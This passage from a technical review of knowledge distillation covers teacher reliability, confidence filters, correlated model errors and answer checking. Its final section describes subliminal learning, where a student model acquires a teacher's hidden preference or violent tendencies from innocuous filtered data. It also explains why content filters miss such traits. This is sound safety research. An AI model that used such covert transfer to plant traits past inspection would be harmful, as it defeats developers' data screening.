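| Rewards plus imitation (KDRL) | 72.8 | 25.0 | 12.1 | 71.5 | 31.0 |
| Imitation, KL(teacher, student) | 73.2 | 32.1 | 16.0 | 71.3 | 33.3 |
| Imitation, KL(student, teacher) | 72.0 | 32.6 | 14.2 | 68.3 | 33.2 |
| AOPD | 78.4 | 35.0 | 15.8 | 74.4 | 32.5 |

AOPD scored 35.0% on AIME24, a 2024 competition for school students, compared with 32.6% for the best run of plain on-policy distillation. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem. AOPD had a larger gain, 5.2 points, on Open-Thoughts, the collection the student trained on. It did slightly worse than plain imitation on HMMT, another competition, and on MultiPL-E.

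AOPD also used the final rewards, information that plain imitation lacked. KDRL, like AOPD, used both rewards and a teacher, but AOPD scored higher on every test in the table. That supports weighting the teacher by advantage over adding the reward and teacher terms together, although the researchers also sampled answers differently for different methods.

The gains were larger when the student taught itself with privileged information. On AIME24, Qwen3-8B scored 41.7% with plain self-distillation and 52.1% with AOPD. Qwen3-1.7B scored 15.6% and 35.0%, respectively.

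AOPD's clearest failure was in biology. On one 50-question test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 36% before training, 44% after plain self-distillation and 32% after AOPD. Chance could easily explain the drop from 36% to 32%, which is only two questions, but one of AOPD's largest gains was on the same test, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 20% to 54%. On a second biology test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct barely changed with AOPD, going from 84.5% to 84.8%.

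### Agreement on answers that fail

AOPD uses the final outcome of an answer because agreement between teacher and student on individual tokens can be misleading. Suppose a student copies 17 from a problem as 71 and then does the remaining arithmetic correctly. Each later step is sensible given the text so far, so the teacher may agree with nearly every token of a wrong answer.

Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, measured this on 1,024 of Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The table divides all the tokens by how closely the two models agreed and by whether the final answer was right.

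| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models agreed | 24.58% | 67.84% |
| Models disagreed | 1.61% | 5.96% |

Ma emphasises that the models agreed on 67.84% of tokens even though the answer was wrong. This share is large mainly because 73.8% of all tokens were in wrong answers and the models agreed on 92.4% of all tokens. If agreement and success were unrelated, the expected share would be 68.2%.

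Agreement between the teacher and the student only weakly predicted success. Of the tokens on which the models agreed, 26.6% were in right answers, compared with 21.3% of those on which they disagreed. A rule that trusts agreement, or treats disagreement as a sign of error, therefore has little basis. The pattern was similar on problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts. The student got 86.9% of its answers right on those problems, but 14.76% of tokens were still ones in wrong answers on which the models agreed.

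Ma then tried three ways of using the final outcome in training. Plain on-policy distillation reached an accuracy of 76.2%, dropping the student's wrong answers gave 75.2%, and also favouring right answers over wrong answers to the same problem gave 77.0%. Ma ran each one only twice, so the differences in accuracy mean little. None of them consistently reduced the share of tokens in agreed-on failures.

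Ma's explanation is that a rule based only on local disagreement and the final outcome cannot find the mistake within a failed answer. Such a rule may be unable to distinguish a correct token before the mistake from a sensible token after it. AOPD has a similar problem within a single answer because it applies one final reward to every token. It has to average over many answers, where tokens that cause failure should appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Locating a mistake more directly would require extra information, such as a label for each step or the results of letting the teacher continue from different points in the student's answer.

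### Teacher entropy and token position

Several methods use less compute by estimating whether the teacher's guidance is useful without checking how the student's answer turns out. The teacher's entropy is an obvious measure to use, but it can be high either because the teacher can't identify a good next step or because several next steps are equally good.

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, assume that it often means the second. On-policy distillation usually minimises KL(student, teacher), which lets the student settle on one of the teacher's preferred tokens and ignore the rest. After such training, a student's next-token distribution had high entropy at only 6.8% of positions, compared with 18.5% for its teacher. The researchers therefore add a second term wherever the teacher's entropy is above 0.8:

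L = KL(student, teacher) + 1[teacher entropy > 0.8] · KL(teacher, student)

The added term penalises the student for missing any option to which the teacher assigns a high probability. This method therefore gives an uncertain teacher more influence, whereas a reliability filter would give it less. For students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.37, 2.39 and 5.05 percentage points, respectively. The average accuracy of a single attempt rose less, by 1.0 to 1.8 points, as expected if the main benefit is more varied answers.

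Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, tested directly whether entropy indicates unreliable teacher predictions. The teacher was Qwen3-4B with the correct answer in its prompt, and the student was the same model without it. They took student answers that had reached the right result and found positions where the teacher's probability was spread over several tokens. They had the student continue from each of these tokens in turn, then checked whether it still solved the problem.

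The student could still reach the right answer at 271 of the 279 positions, but at the other eight the teacher's alternatives usually led it to a wrong answer. The researchers scored each signal by how often it ranked one of those eight above one of the 271, so guessing would score 50%. Measures of the teacher's uncertainty scored at most 57%, while position in the text scored 83%, because the eight tended to come early. With so few of them, the plausible range for the 83% is 66% to 95%.

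The method gives later tokens more weight, with r running from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end:

weight = 0.25 + 0.75 · σ((r − 0.30) / 0.10)

σ is the logistic function used earlier for *JetCoRD*. The weight is about 0.29 at the beginning, 0.91 halfway through and almost 1 at the end. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 76.2% on AIME 2024 and from 66.7% to 67.8% on AIME 2025, but fell from 43.9% to 43.3% on HMMT 2025. Over four tests, the average gain was 0.4 points. In the same comparison, Jin and colleagues' entropy rule matched plain self-distillation on one test and did 1 to 2 points worse on the other three.

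A token's position may reflect how much the token affects the result more than how reliable the teacher is. Near the end of a correct answer, most of the work is done, so almost any reasonable token leads to the same result. The teacher's advice there is harmless, but it doesn't necessarily deserve more weight. Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion about late tokens, finding that the teacher's advice on them is often unhelpful and that training only on the beginning of each answer can be enough.

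### Looking a few steps ahead

Another approach, which takes more computation, is to try the teacher's advice and see what the student does next. FutureBridge, a method by Chen and colleagues, replaces the student's action that the teacher supports least with one from the teacher, then lets the student continue alone for a few turns. It measures the share of tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and adds the teacher's action to the training data only if that share is higher in the new continuation than in the original.

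With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, FutureBridge had an average success rate of 35.0% over the three simulated environments, compared with 18.4% for plain on-policy distillation. The fairer comparison is with TCOD-B2F, an existing method that FutureBridge builds on, which reached 27.3%. With a larger student, FutureBridge's gain over TCOD-B2F was 5.2 points.

The check depends on how highly the teacher rates what follows, not on whether the task succeeds. It can reject guidance the student can't follow, which is the problem in the two-route task. But a teacher with a blind spot may favour a mistaken action and also rate the text that follows highly, in which case the check would accept the action. AOPD would penalise that action if it led to failure, but it needs a reward to do so.

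### Advice on problems the teacher fails

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* that developers who check final answers and drop every problem the teacher gets wrong may remove useful training. For each of two students, the researchers compared two teachers, using one set of 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved and another of 7,000 that both had failed. They distilled each teacher on each set separately. The table gives the student's change in average accuracy on six sets of competition problems.

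| Student | Teacher | Trained on problems teacher solved | Trained on problems teacher failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The choice of teacher mattered far more than whether that teacher had solved the problems. The two successful teachers had extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, while the others were trained with the same recipe as their students. Yang and colleagues think the student learns a general way of reasoning, including where to keep several options open. They changed an unsuccessful teacher so that its entropy rose and fell in the same places as a successful teacher's, without changing which tokens it preferred. The modified teacher improved the student.

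This does not mean that the teacher's errors are harmless. A problem counted as failed after a single wrong attempt, which is weak evidence that the teacher could not solve it. Ma's teacher was right in 38% of its attempts but solved 56% of problems at least once in four tries. A teacher that fails a problem can also give good guidance on most of the steps. The failed problems were presumably harder too, which could make them better practice. Overall accuracy also does not show whether students repeated their teachers' particular mistakes.

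*Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* keeps the problems the teacher failed to solve but gives them less weight. It first trains a copy of the student only on problems the teacher solved. For each stored student answer to a failed problem, it then measures how much this training raised or lowered the probability of the answer's tokens. Answers whose token probabilities rose most or fell least, and did so most steadily, get a weight of 0.35 in the final training. The middle group gets 0.25, and the rest get 0.15. Solved problems keep a weight of 1.

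For a student with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on three mathematics competitions depended on how the failed problems were weighted:

| Weight on failed problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (treated like the others) | 55.0% |
| 0 (dropped) | 55.5% |
| 0.50 | 56.3% |
| 0.25 | 56.4% |
| 0.15 | 56.6% |
| By group | 57.1% |

Any reduced weight did better than either extreme. Sorting the answers into groups added only 0.5 points over the best single weight, and moving the group boundaries changed the result by up to 0.7 points. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by giving all failed problems the same low weight, which also avoids training the extra copy of the student. That copy increased training from about 11 to 22 GPU hours, still below the 36 to 48 needed by methods that generate new answers throughout training.

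The method also improved the student's programming, but the training problems came without tests. The teacher therefore counted as successful whenever it finished normally and produced a valid program in the required format, even if the program did the wrong thing.

### Stored answers and fresh ones

Training on stored answers takes less compute but repeats any bad advice they contain. With fresh answers, the student can start producing text for which the teacher's advice is less useful.

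*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches for 17 pairs of teacher and student. In one, the student wrote all its answers before training, and the researchers reused them with stored teacher scores. In the other, the student wrote new answers throughout training. Stored answers gave better results for 14 of the 17 pairs.

The gain from stored answers was largest when the student and teacher had little overlap at the start between their 64 most probable tokens at each position. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.73, although many of the pairs shared a student or teacher and so were not independent. With an overlap of 59%, one student finished 9.4 points higher when it used stored answers. With an overlap of 89%, another reached 74.1% either way.

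Zhao and colleagues suggest that fresh answers from poorly matched students grow long and include text the teacher would never write. In support of this, allowing longer answers during training hurt a low-overlap pair and helped a high-overlap one. When low-overlap students switched to fresh answers after training on stored ones, their performance also fell back to the level that fresh answers alone had produced.

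For both pairs tested, training on stored answers worked better when the student had written them than when the teacher had. The student also had to be competent already. When it was a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, its early answers were too poor, and training on fresh ones worked better.

Stored advice can also fail if it contains too little information. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, studied a student that answers questions by searching over several turns. They stored the teacher's probability for each token the student had written, but not for alternatives. The table gives average scores on five sets of questions, measured by overlap with the correct answers.

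| Training | Teacher: MiroThinker | Teacher: Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 47.8 | 45.2 |
| Stored, written token only | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| Fresh answers | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Stored, with likely alternatives | 50.5 | 49.5 |

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the student can learn from a single stored number that its probability is too high, but not which token to prefer instead. It can lower the loss by spreading the difference over many poor alternatives. In the experiment, the student's distributions became flatter and moved further from the teacher's. When the researchers also stored the probabilities of likely alternatives, the student did slightly better than with fresh answers, using about a tenth of the training compute.

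Zhao and colleagues had also stored only the written token's probability, and it worked well for their mathematics problems. The mismatch between teacher and student was worse in search, where the teacher gave 27% of the student's tokens a clearly lower probability than the student did, compared with 13% in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that stored answers help most when the two models differ. Differences in set-up may explain the conflict, since the two studies measured the mismatch differently and the search student had already trained on its teacher's answers. No experiment has yet varied the task, the mismatch and the amount of stored information separately.

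## Trials that judge the teacher without known answers

Developers often use distillation because labels are scarce. They train a teacher on a few labelled examples, and the teacher then labels a much larger set for the student. That larger set has no known answers, so neither a correctness filter nor a label term can work on it. The developer has to judge the teacher by something else, such as its confidence, a second model's output or a check on the final result.

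### Confidence thresholds

The simplest rule drops every example on which the teacher's top probability is below a threshold. Suppose a digit classifier labels 1,000 new images and gets 200 wrong. Of these, 140 are smudged digits, on which it is usually unsure. The other 60 are 7s with a crossbar, which it confidently reads as 2s. A threshold of 0.9 might have this effect:

| | Dropped (below 0.9) | Kept (0.9 or above) |
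|---|---|---|
| Right | 150 | 650 |
| Wrong, smudged digit | 130 | 10 |
| Wrong, crossed 7 read as 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 280 | 720 |

The error rate falls from 20% to 9.7%, but the mislabelled 7s now make up 8.3% of the training data instead of 6%. Most of the errors the threshold removed were scattered, and correct labels on similar images might have outweighed them anyway. The threshold also removed 150 correct labels, probably on harder digits that the student could have learned from.

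A threshold is easier to interpret if the teacher is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated teacher is right about 90% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 0.9. If the average confidence of the 720 kept predictions were 0.97, a calibrated teacher would get about 22 of them wrong, not 70.

A developer can use a small labelled set to adjust the teacher's confidence scores to match its measured accuracy. This gives a better estimate of how many errors will pass the threshold, but it doesn't show which labels are wrong. An adjustment that lowers every 0.97 to 0.90 affects misread crossed 7s and correctly read digits equally. A teacher can be calibrated on average and still misread every crossed 7, if it is underconfident about other digits.

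A classifier can be confident in many of its errors. *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Modal Teacher Fusion*, by Mansourian, Babaei and Kasaei, reports that a CIFAR-100 classifier mislabeled 2,441 of 10,000 images and was confident in 1,211 of those wrong answers. A filter that kept only the confident answers would have kept about half of the errors.

### Estimating the teacher's noise from a few labels

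*Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* also takes the student's state into account. Its weight for each example is:

weight = 1 / (1 + p · (d − 1))

Here p is the probability that the teacher's label is wrong. The distortion, d, is the student's loss on the wrong label divided by its loss on the true one. Suppose p is 0.2 and the student assigns a probability of 0.8 to the true class and 0.1 to the wrong one. Its loss is 0.22 on the true label and 2.30 on the wrong one, so d is 10.3 and the weight is 0.35. Averaged over the teacher's right and wrong labels, the weighted loss is 0.22, which equals the loss on the true label.

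Neither p nor d is known for an unlabelled example. The researchers estimate both from labelled examples that the teacher did not train on. For each new example, they average over the labelled ones on which the teacher and student were about as confident as they are on the new one. With 2,000 labelled examples, each average covers about 22.

The gains were modest. With 7,500 labels on CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 69.0%, and on ImageNet it rose by less than 0.2 points. Updating the weights after every pass through the data usually helped more. That version reached 70.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.3% for an existing scheme that used only the teacher's uncertainty, but the two were about equal on CIFAR-100.

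The method cannot undo a mistake that the student already shares with the teacher. In that case d is below 1, and the formula gives a weight above 1, which would reinforce the mistake. The researchers therefore cap the weight at 1.

Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *SLaM*, changed the student's prediction instead of the weight. With two classes, their loss compares the teacher's label with this mixture:

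mixed probability = a · p_student + (1 − a) · (1 − p_student)

Here a is the teacher's estimated accuracy on examples like this one. If a is 0.8, the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, and the teacher's label is "dog", the ordinary loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. The mixed probability of "dog" is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23, which lowers the loss to 1.47. If the student is certain of the true class, its mixed probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which match how often the teacher is right and wrong. The average loss is therefore lowest when the student predicts the true class rather than the teacher's label. With more classes, the method spreads the teacher's possible error over its few most probable answers.

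The researchers estimated a by fitting a rising step function that predicts the teacher's accuracy from its margin (the gap between its top two probabilities). They used 500 held-out labels for CIFAR and 10,000 for ImageNet. The table compares student accuracies in their tests.

| Dataset and labels for the teacher | Teacher | Plain distillation | Weighted | SLaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 61.3% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 66.8% |
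| CIFAR-10, 17,500 | 78.6% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 36.0% | 37.9% | 38.6% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 17,500 | 62.1% | 63.5% | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet, 5% | 39.5% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet, 30% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 69.2% | 69.1% |

SLaM helped most with poor teachers and hardly at all with good ones. Kontonis and colleagues reported the best test accuracy each student reached during training, which somewhat overstates every method's performance.

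The noise model also assumes that a mistaken teacher picks at random among its few most probable wrong answers, which describes scattered errors. On a crossed 7, the teacher's margin is large, so the estimate of a is close to 1 and the method reduces to plain distillation.

### Where confidence predicts almost nothing

In text generation, confidence may not even be a rough guide. In *When Does Knowledge Distillation Hurt?*, Sumit, Srizon and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to summarise Bangla news, using 141,200 articles with reference summaries. To find out where the teacher's signal was useful, they took 5,000 articles and compared the gradient of the distillation loss on each with the gradient that would lower the loss on 300 validation articles. For 51.3% of the 5,000 articles, the teacher's signal did not point in a helpful direction.

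The teacher's confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in usefulness, and its more confident outputs were very slightly less useful. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summaries on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.2365 without a teacher, 0.2368 with plain distillation and 0.2364 with weights based on the teacher's entropy.

The researchers then trained a separate model to predict each article's usefulness from 13 features and weighted the teacher accordingly. The student scored 0.2541, but better selection may not explain that score. The formula turns an alignment between −1 and 1 into a weight between 0 and 1. Alignment averaged 0.16 for useful articles and −0.17 for the rest, giving weights of about 0.58 and 0.42, which is close to halving the teacher's influence on every article. Comparing this student with one trained at a constant weight of 0.5 would show how much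 the selection added.

### Asking a second model

A second teacher can expose some errors that the first one makes confidently. Mansourian and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the 2026 Findings of the computer vision conference CVPR, used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They averaged the two models' logits, with a weight of 0.7 on the original teacher and 0.3 on CLIP. These are the counts for 10,000 CIFAR-100 pictures:

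| | Right, certain | Right, uncertain | Wrong, uncertain | Wrong, certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6,914 | 645 | 1,230 | 1,211 |
| CLIP | 4,436 | 2,892 | 2,398 | 274 |
| Combined | 7,276 | 1,173 | 1,112 | 439 |

CLIP was slightly less accurate than the teacher, but combining the two cut the confident errors by 64% and raised accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%. The two models were trained on very different data, so their errors often differed.

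The students gained much less. Across 14 teacher-student pairs, replacing the teacher's logits with the combined ones raised student accuracy by an average of about 1 point over plain distillation. One likely reason is that the original teachers made few errors on the training pictures, which left little for CLIP to correct.

Some of the gain may also have come from simply perturbing the teacher's output. On ImageNet, the combined teacher reduced the student's error by 0.49 points compared with plain distillation. TeKAP, an earlier method, reduced it by 0.26 points using only perturbed copies of a single teacher. Mansourian and colleagues also expect CLIP to help less in fields that its training data covers poorly, such as medical imaging.

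Sumit and colleagues trained summarisation students with two teachers. Their method gives the first teacher more weight on words where it is confident. The second teacher affects only the student's internal representation of the article, so the method never checks whether the teachers agree on a particular word. The method scored 0.2587 on Bangla, but its students trained at six times the learning rate of the student without a teacher, which makes the comparison unreliable.

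They then tested 15 other languages, with 1,500 articles each. The loss still included the true summaries throughout. Before training, they had grouped the languages by how well they expected the two teachers to know each one.

| Expected relation of the teachers | Average change in ROUGE-L | Languages that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the language well | +0.0018 | Indonesian, Nepali |
| Strengths differ | +0.0162 | Pashto |
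| Both weak | −0.0046 | Punjabi, Marathi |

The students beat training without a teacher in 10 of the 15 languages. Chance alone would produce at least 10 wins about 15% of the time, and the average gain of 0.0044 was not statistically significant. Russian accounted for more than half of the middle group's gain. The pattern is plausible, since a second teacher adds most when it has learned different things from the first, but one run per language is too little to establish it.

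The method failed clearly with larger models. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 0.2160 without a teacher and 0.2104 with two Qwen teachers at fixed weights. It scored 0.1740 with the full method and 0.1169 with weighting by confidence alone. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the student was already too close to its teachers to gain from them, but that doesn't explain why the weighting did so much more harm than fixed weights. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), an earlier study of the same techniques, found that plain distillation gave the most consistent gains.

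### When models agree on the same mistake

Keeping only the answers that two teachers agree on works well if their errors are independent. Suppose two teachers each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. In the first column below, their errors are independent. In the second, both are wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
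|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Same wrong answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Disagree (dropped) | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| Error rate among kept answers | 2.0% | 9.1% |

With shared errors, the filter keeps more than a third of each teacher's mistakes.

The 60% is an average measured in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 language models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because good models would then agree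 on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

Later tests found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote included weaker models, so shared errors may not be the only reason it did worse than the best model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. With that correlation, averaging the forecasts of three equally good models would reduce error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

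A single teacher can also repeat the same mistake across attempts. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found mathematics problems that a model usually got wrong, with nearly the same wrong answer each time. Choosing the most common answer from several attempts would make that wrong answer look reliable.

### Checking the final answer

A teacher's solutions can be checked more objectively in mathematics and programming. A developer may have no worked solution to a problem but still know its final answer, or have tests that a program must pass. In rejection sampling, the teacher writes several solutions to each problem, and the student trains only on those that pass the check.

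*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) applies the same idea to on-policy distillation. The teacher attempts each problem several times, and the method uses its guidance on that problem only if enough attempts pass. Because this test measures results instead of confidence, it can catch problems on which the teacher is confidently wrong. A rough yes-or-no decision worked well enough that ranking the problems precisely was unnecessary.

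The share of solutions a final-answer check removes depends on the problems. In *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (2026), the teacher's final answer was wrong in 5.0% of examples from GSM8K and 11.7% of those from AQUA, a harder multiple-choice set. On competition-style problems, the check can remove more than half of the solutions.

The final-answer check can also pass solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Crossing out the two 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, the correct answer, but a student that learns this method would wrongly simplify 26/63 to 2/3. Correct guesses can pass too. If all 1,173 wrong answers in the AQUA examples had come from blind guesses among five options, about 293 other guesses would have been right and stayed in the training data. The check would also miss any trait that doesn't change the answer.

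Finding faulty reasoning takes much more work. For *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), four annotators with mathematical training read 680 solutions to look for right answers with flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a language model to find the first flawed step, such as a guess, a logical error or a missing step. This takes less human work, but a model may overlook errors that it would make itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because they shared some of its mistakes.

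Giving the teacher the answer in advance does not solve the problem. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites a controlled study in which explanations written to fit a known answer could make distillation worse, even though every final answer was correct.

### Training on right and wrong solutions

Removing wrong solutions has made little difference to students' accuracy. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers to mathematics problems and filtered them in different ways. For each filter, they trained a student with 7 billion parameters on 31,600 of the remaining answers. Training on a random selection gave a score of 64.8% on mathematics tests, training on answers that a GPT model had judged correct gave 61.4%, and training on all 63,200 answers gave 65.6%. None of their filters for mathematics, code or science improved results enough to justify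 discarding data. However, the GPT filter relied on a model's judgement, so it is not a clean test of removing wrong answers.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. The final answer matched the known one in 22,222 solutions and was wrong in 25,778. The researchers trained some students only on the right solutions and others only on the wrong ones. Students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones, and made 94.7% of their improvement. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups' averages usually differed by about a point or less.

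The two sets differed in more than correctness. The wrong set was 16% larger and, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, presumably had a larger share of hard problems. Comparing equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to the same problems would isolate the effect of correctness.

With only 512 right solutions, a small student averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests. Adding five times as many wrong solutions raised this to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew.

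Yu and colleagues think students mainly learn how to work through a problem step by step, which a solution with one arithmetic slip can still show. In support of this, they trained students only on problems those students could already solve at least seven times out of eight. These students had few new answers to learn, but they improved about as much as students trained on a random selection of problems.

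The researchers also tested some students on the problems they had been trained on. One student with 4 billion parameters solved 13.1% of them before training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions and 36.4% after training on right ones, so it had not just memorised the wrong answers. But it still failed almost two-thirds of the problems, and its accuracy doesn't show how often it gave the same wrong answers as its teacher.

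## Experiments in which traits pass through filtered data

Experiments on subliminal learning show that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Filtering a teacher's outputs can therefore miss something that harms the student, because a filter only removes problems that are visible in the outputs.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. In their main experiment, a language model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, came to prefer owls too.

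Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with other animals:

1. The teacher receives a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that says it loves wolves and thinks about them all the time. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter deletes every answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
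3. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the teacher's system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "wolf".

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. The students were trained with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and learning a small set of additions to them. A LoRA's rank determines how complex those additions can be. All the students in this table were trained with Qwen's default system prompt.

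| LoRA rank | Tested with the same prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

At rank 32, students mentioned wolves more than five times as often as the original model did. At rank 2, students almost stopped mentioning wolves, so fine-tuning on numbers can also move a student's answers away from the teacher's preference.

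That makes the untrained model a weak control. A better control is a student trained on numbers that the same model generated without the animal prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) included such students and compared their internal changes with the change that the trait prompt causes in the teacher. The cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) stayed near 0.1 in the control students and rose steadily in students trained on the prompted teacher's numbers.

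Harmful traits can pass in the same way. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026), a news report on the original study, describes students that picked up violent tendencies from training data with no references to violence. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of two teachers to different degrees and distilled them using only benign data. Tests on 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers showed transfer from both teachers. With Llama-2, transfer began abruptly once the alteration passed a threshold.

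Cloud and colleagues found the effect with code and written reasoning as well as with numbers. According to *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an article by the software vendor Penligent, neither people nor language models could reliably identify the trait by reading the original data.

### Why imitation can move the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. A model with two weights can illustrate the idea. Suppose its output for one input is w₁ + 2w₂, and the teacher and student both start with both weights at zero.

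Training on some trait moves the teacher to w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = −0.1. Its output for this input is now 0.1, while the student's is still 0. The student takes one gradient step, with a step size of 0.1, to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs. This moves it to w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 0.02. Its second weight is now further from the teacher's, but its first weight is enough closer that the squared distance between the two models' weights falls from 0.1000 to 0.0985.

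This happens for any input. Multiplying the student's change in each weight by the teacher's change and adding the results gives:

student's change · teacher's change = step size × (difference in output)²

The right side cannot be negative, so if the teacher's change was a small step that reduced the loss on its trait, the student's step either reduces that loss too or leaves it the same. This holds even if the input is unrelated to the trait.

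The proof assumes that the teacher is still close to the shared starting point, and it covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may lose the alignment, especially if the teacher has moved far from that point. The student also learns nothing if the change in the teacher does not affect its outputs on the chosen inputs.

The theorem holds for any choice of inputs, so it still applies when the developer avoids prompts about the trait. But it assumes that the student imitates the teacher's full output on those inputs. A filter that rejects some answers because of their content changes what the student imitates, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. The wolf preference survived a strict filter in the experiment, a result that the theorem makes plausible but does not imply.

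### A classifier trained on noise

The effect also occurs in a small image classifier, without any text. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which the network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on 60,000 images of random noise.

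During training, the student never saw a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. It still classified an average of 55.3% of the test digits correctly over 100 runs, while guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Kitkana and Arora then checked whether the mechanism in the theorem continues beyond the first training step. At each step, they compared the direction that best imitates the teacher with the direction that best improves digit classification. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they overlapped slightly on 78% of steps. When they removed the shared part from every update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. The small but persistent overlap was therefore enough to teach the student most of the skill. Removing it required labelled digits, and a developer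 trying to block an unknown trait would not have the equivalent labels.

Hinton and colleagues' student model learned about 3s from probabilities that referred to 3s. The extra outputs in this experiment have no assigned meaning, so inspecting the targets could not reveal what a student would learn from them.

### Different base models

The theorem gives no reason to expect transfer between models that started from different weights, because the same change in output can come from quite different internal changes. Cloud and colleagues did not reliably find the effect across different base models.

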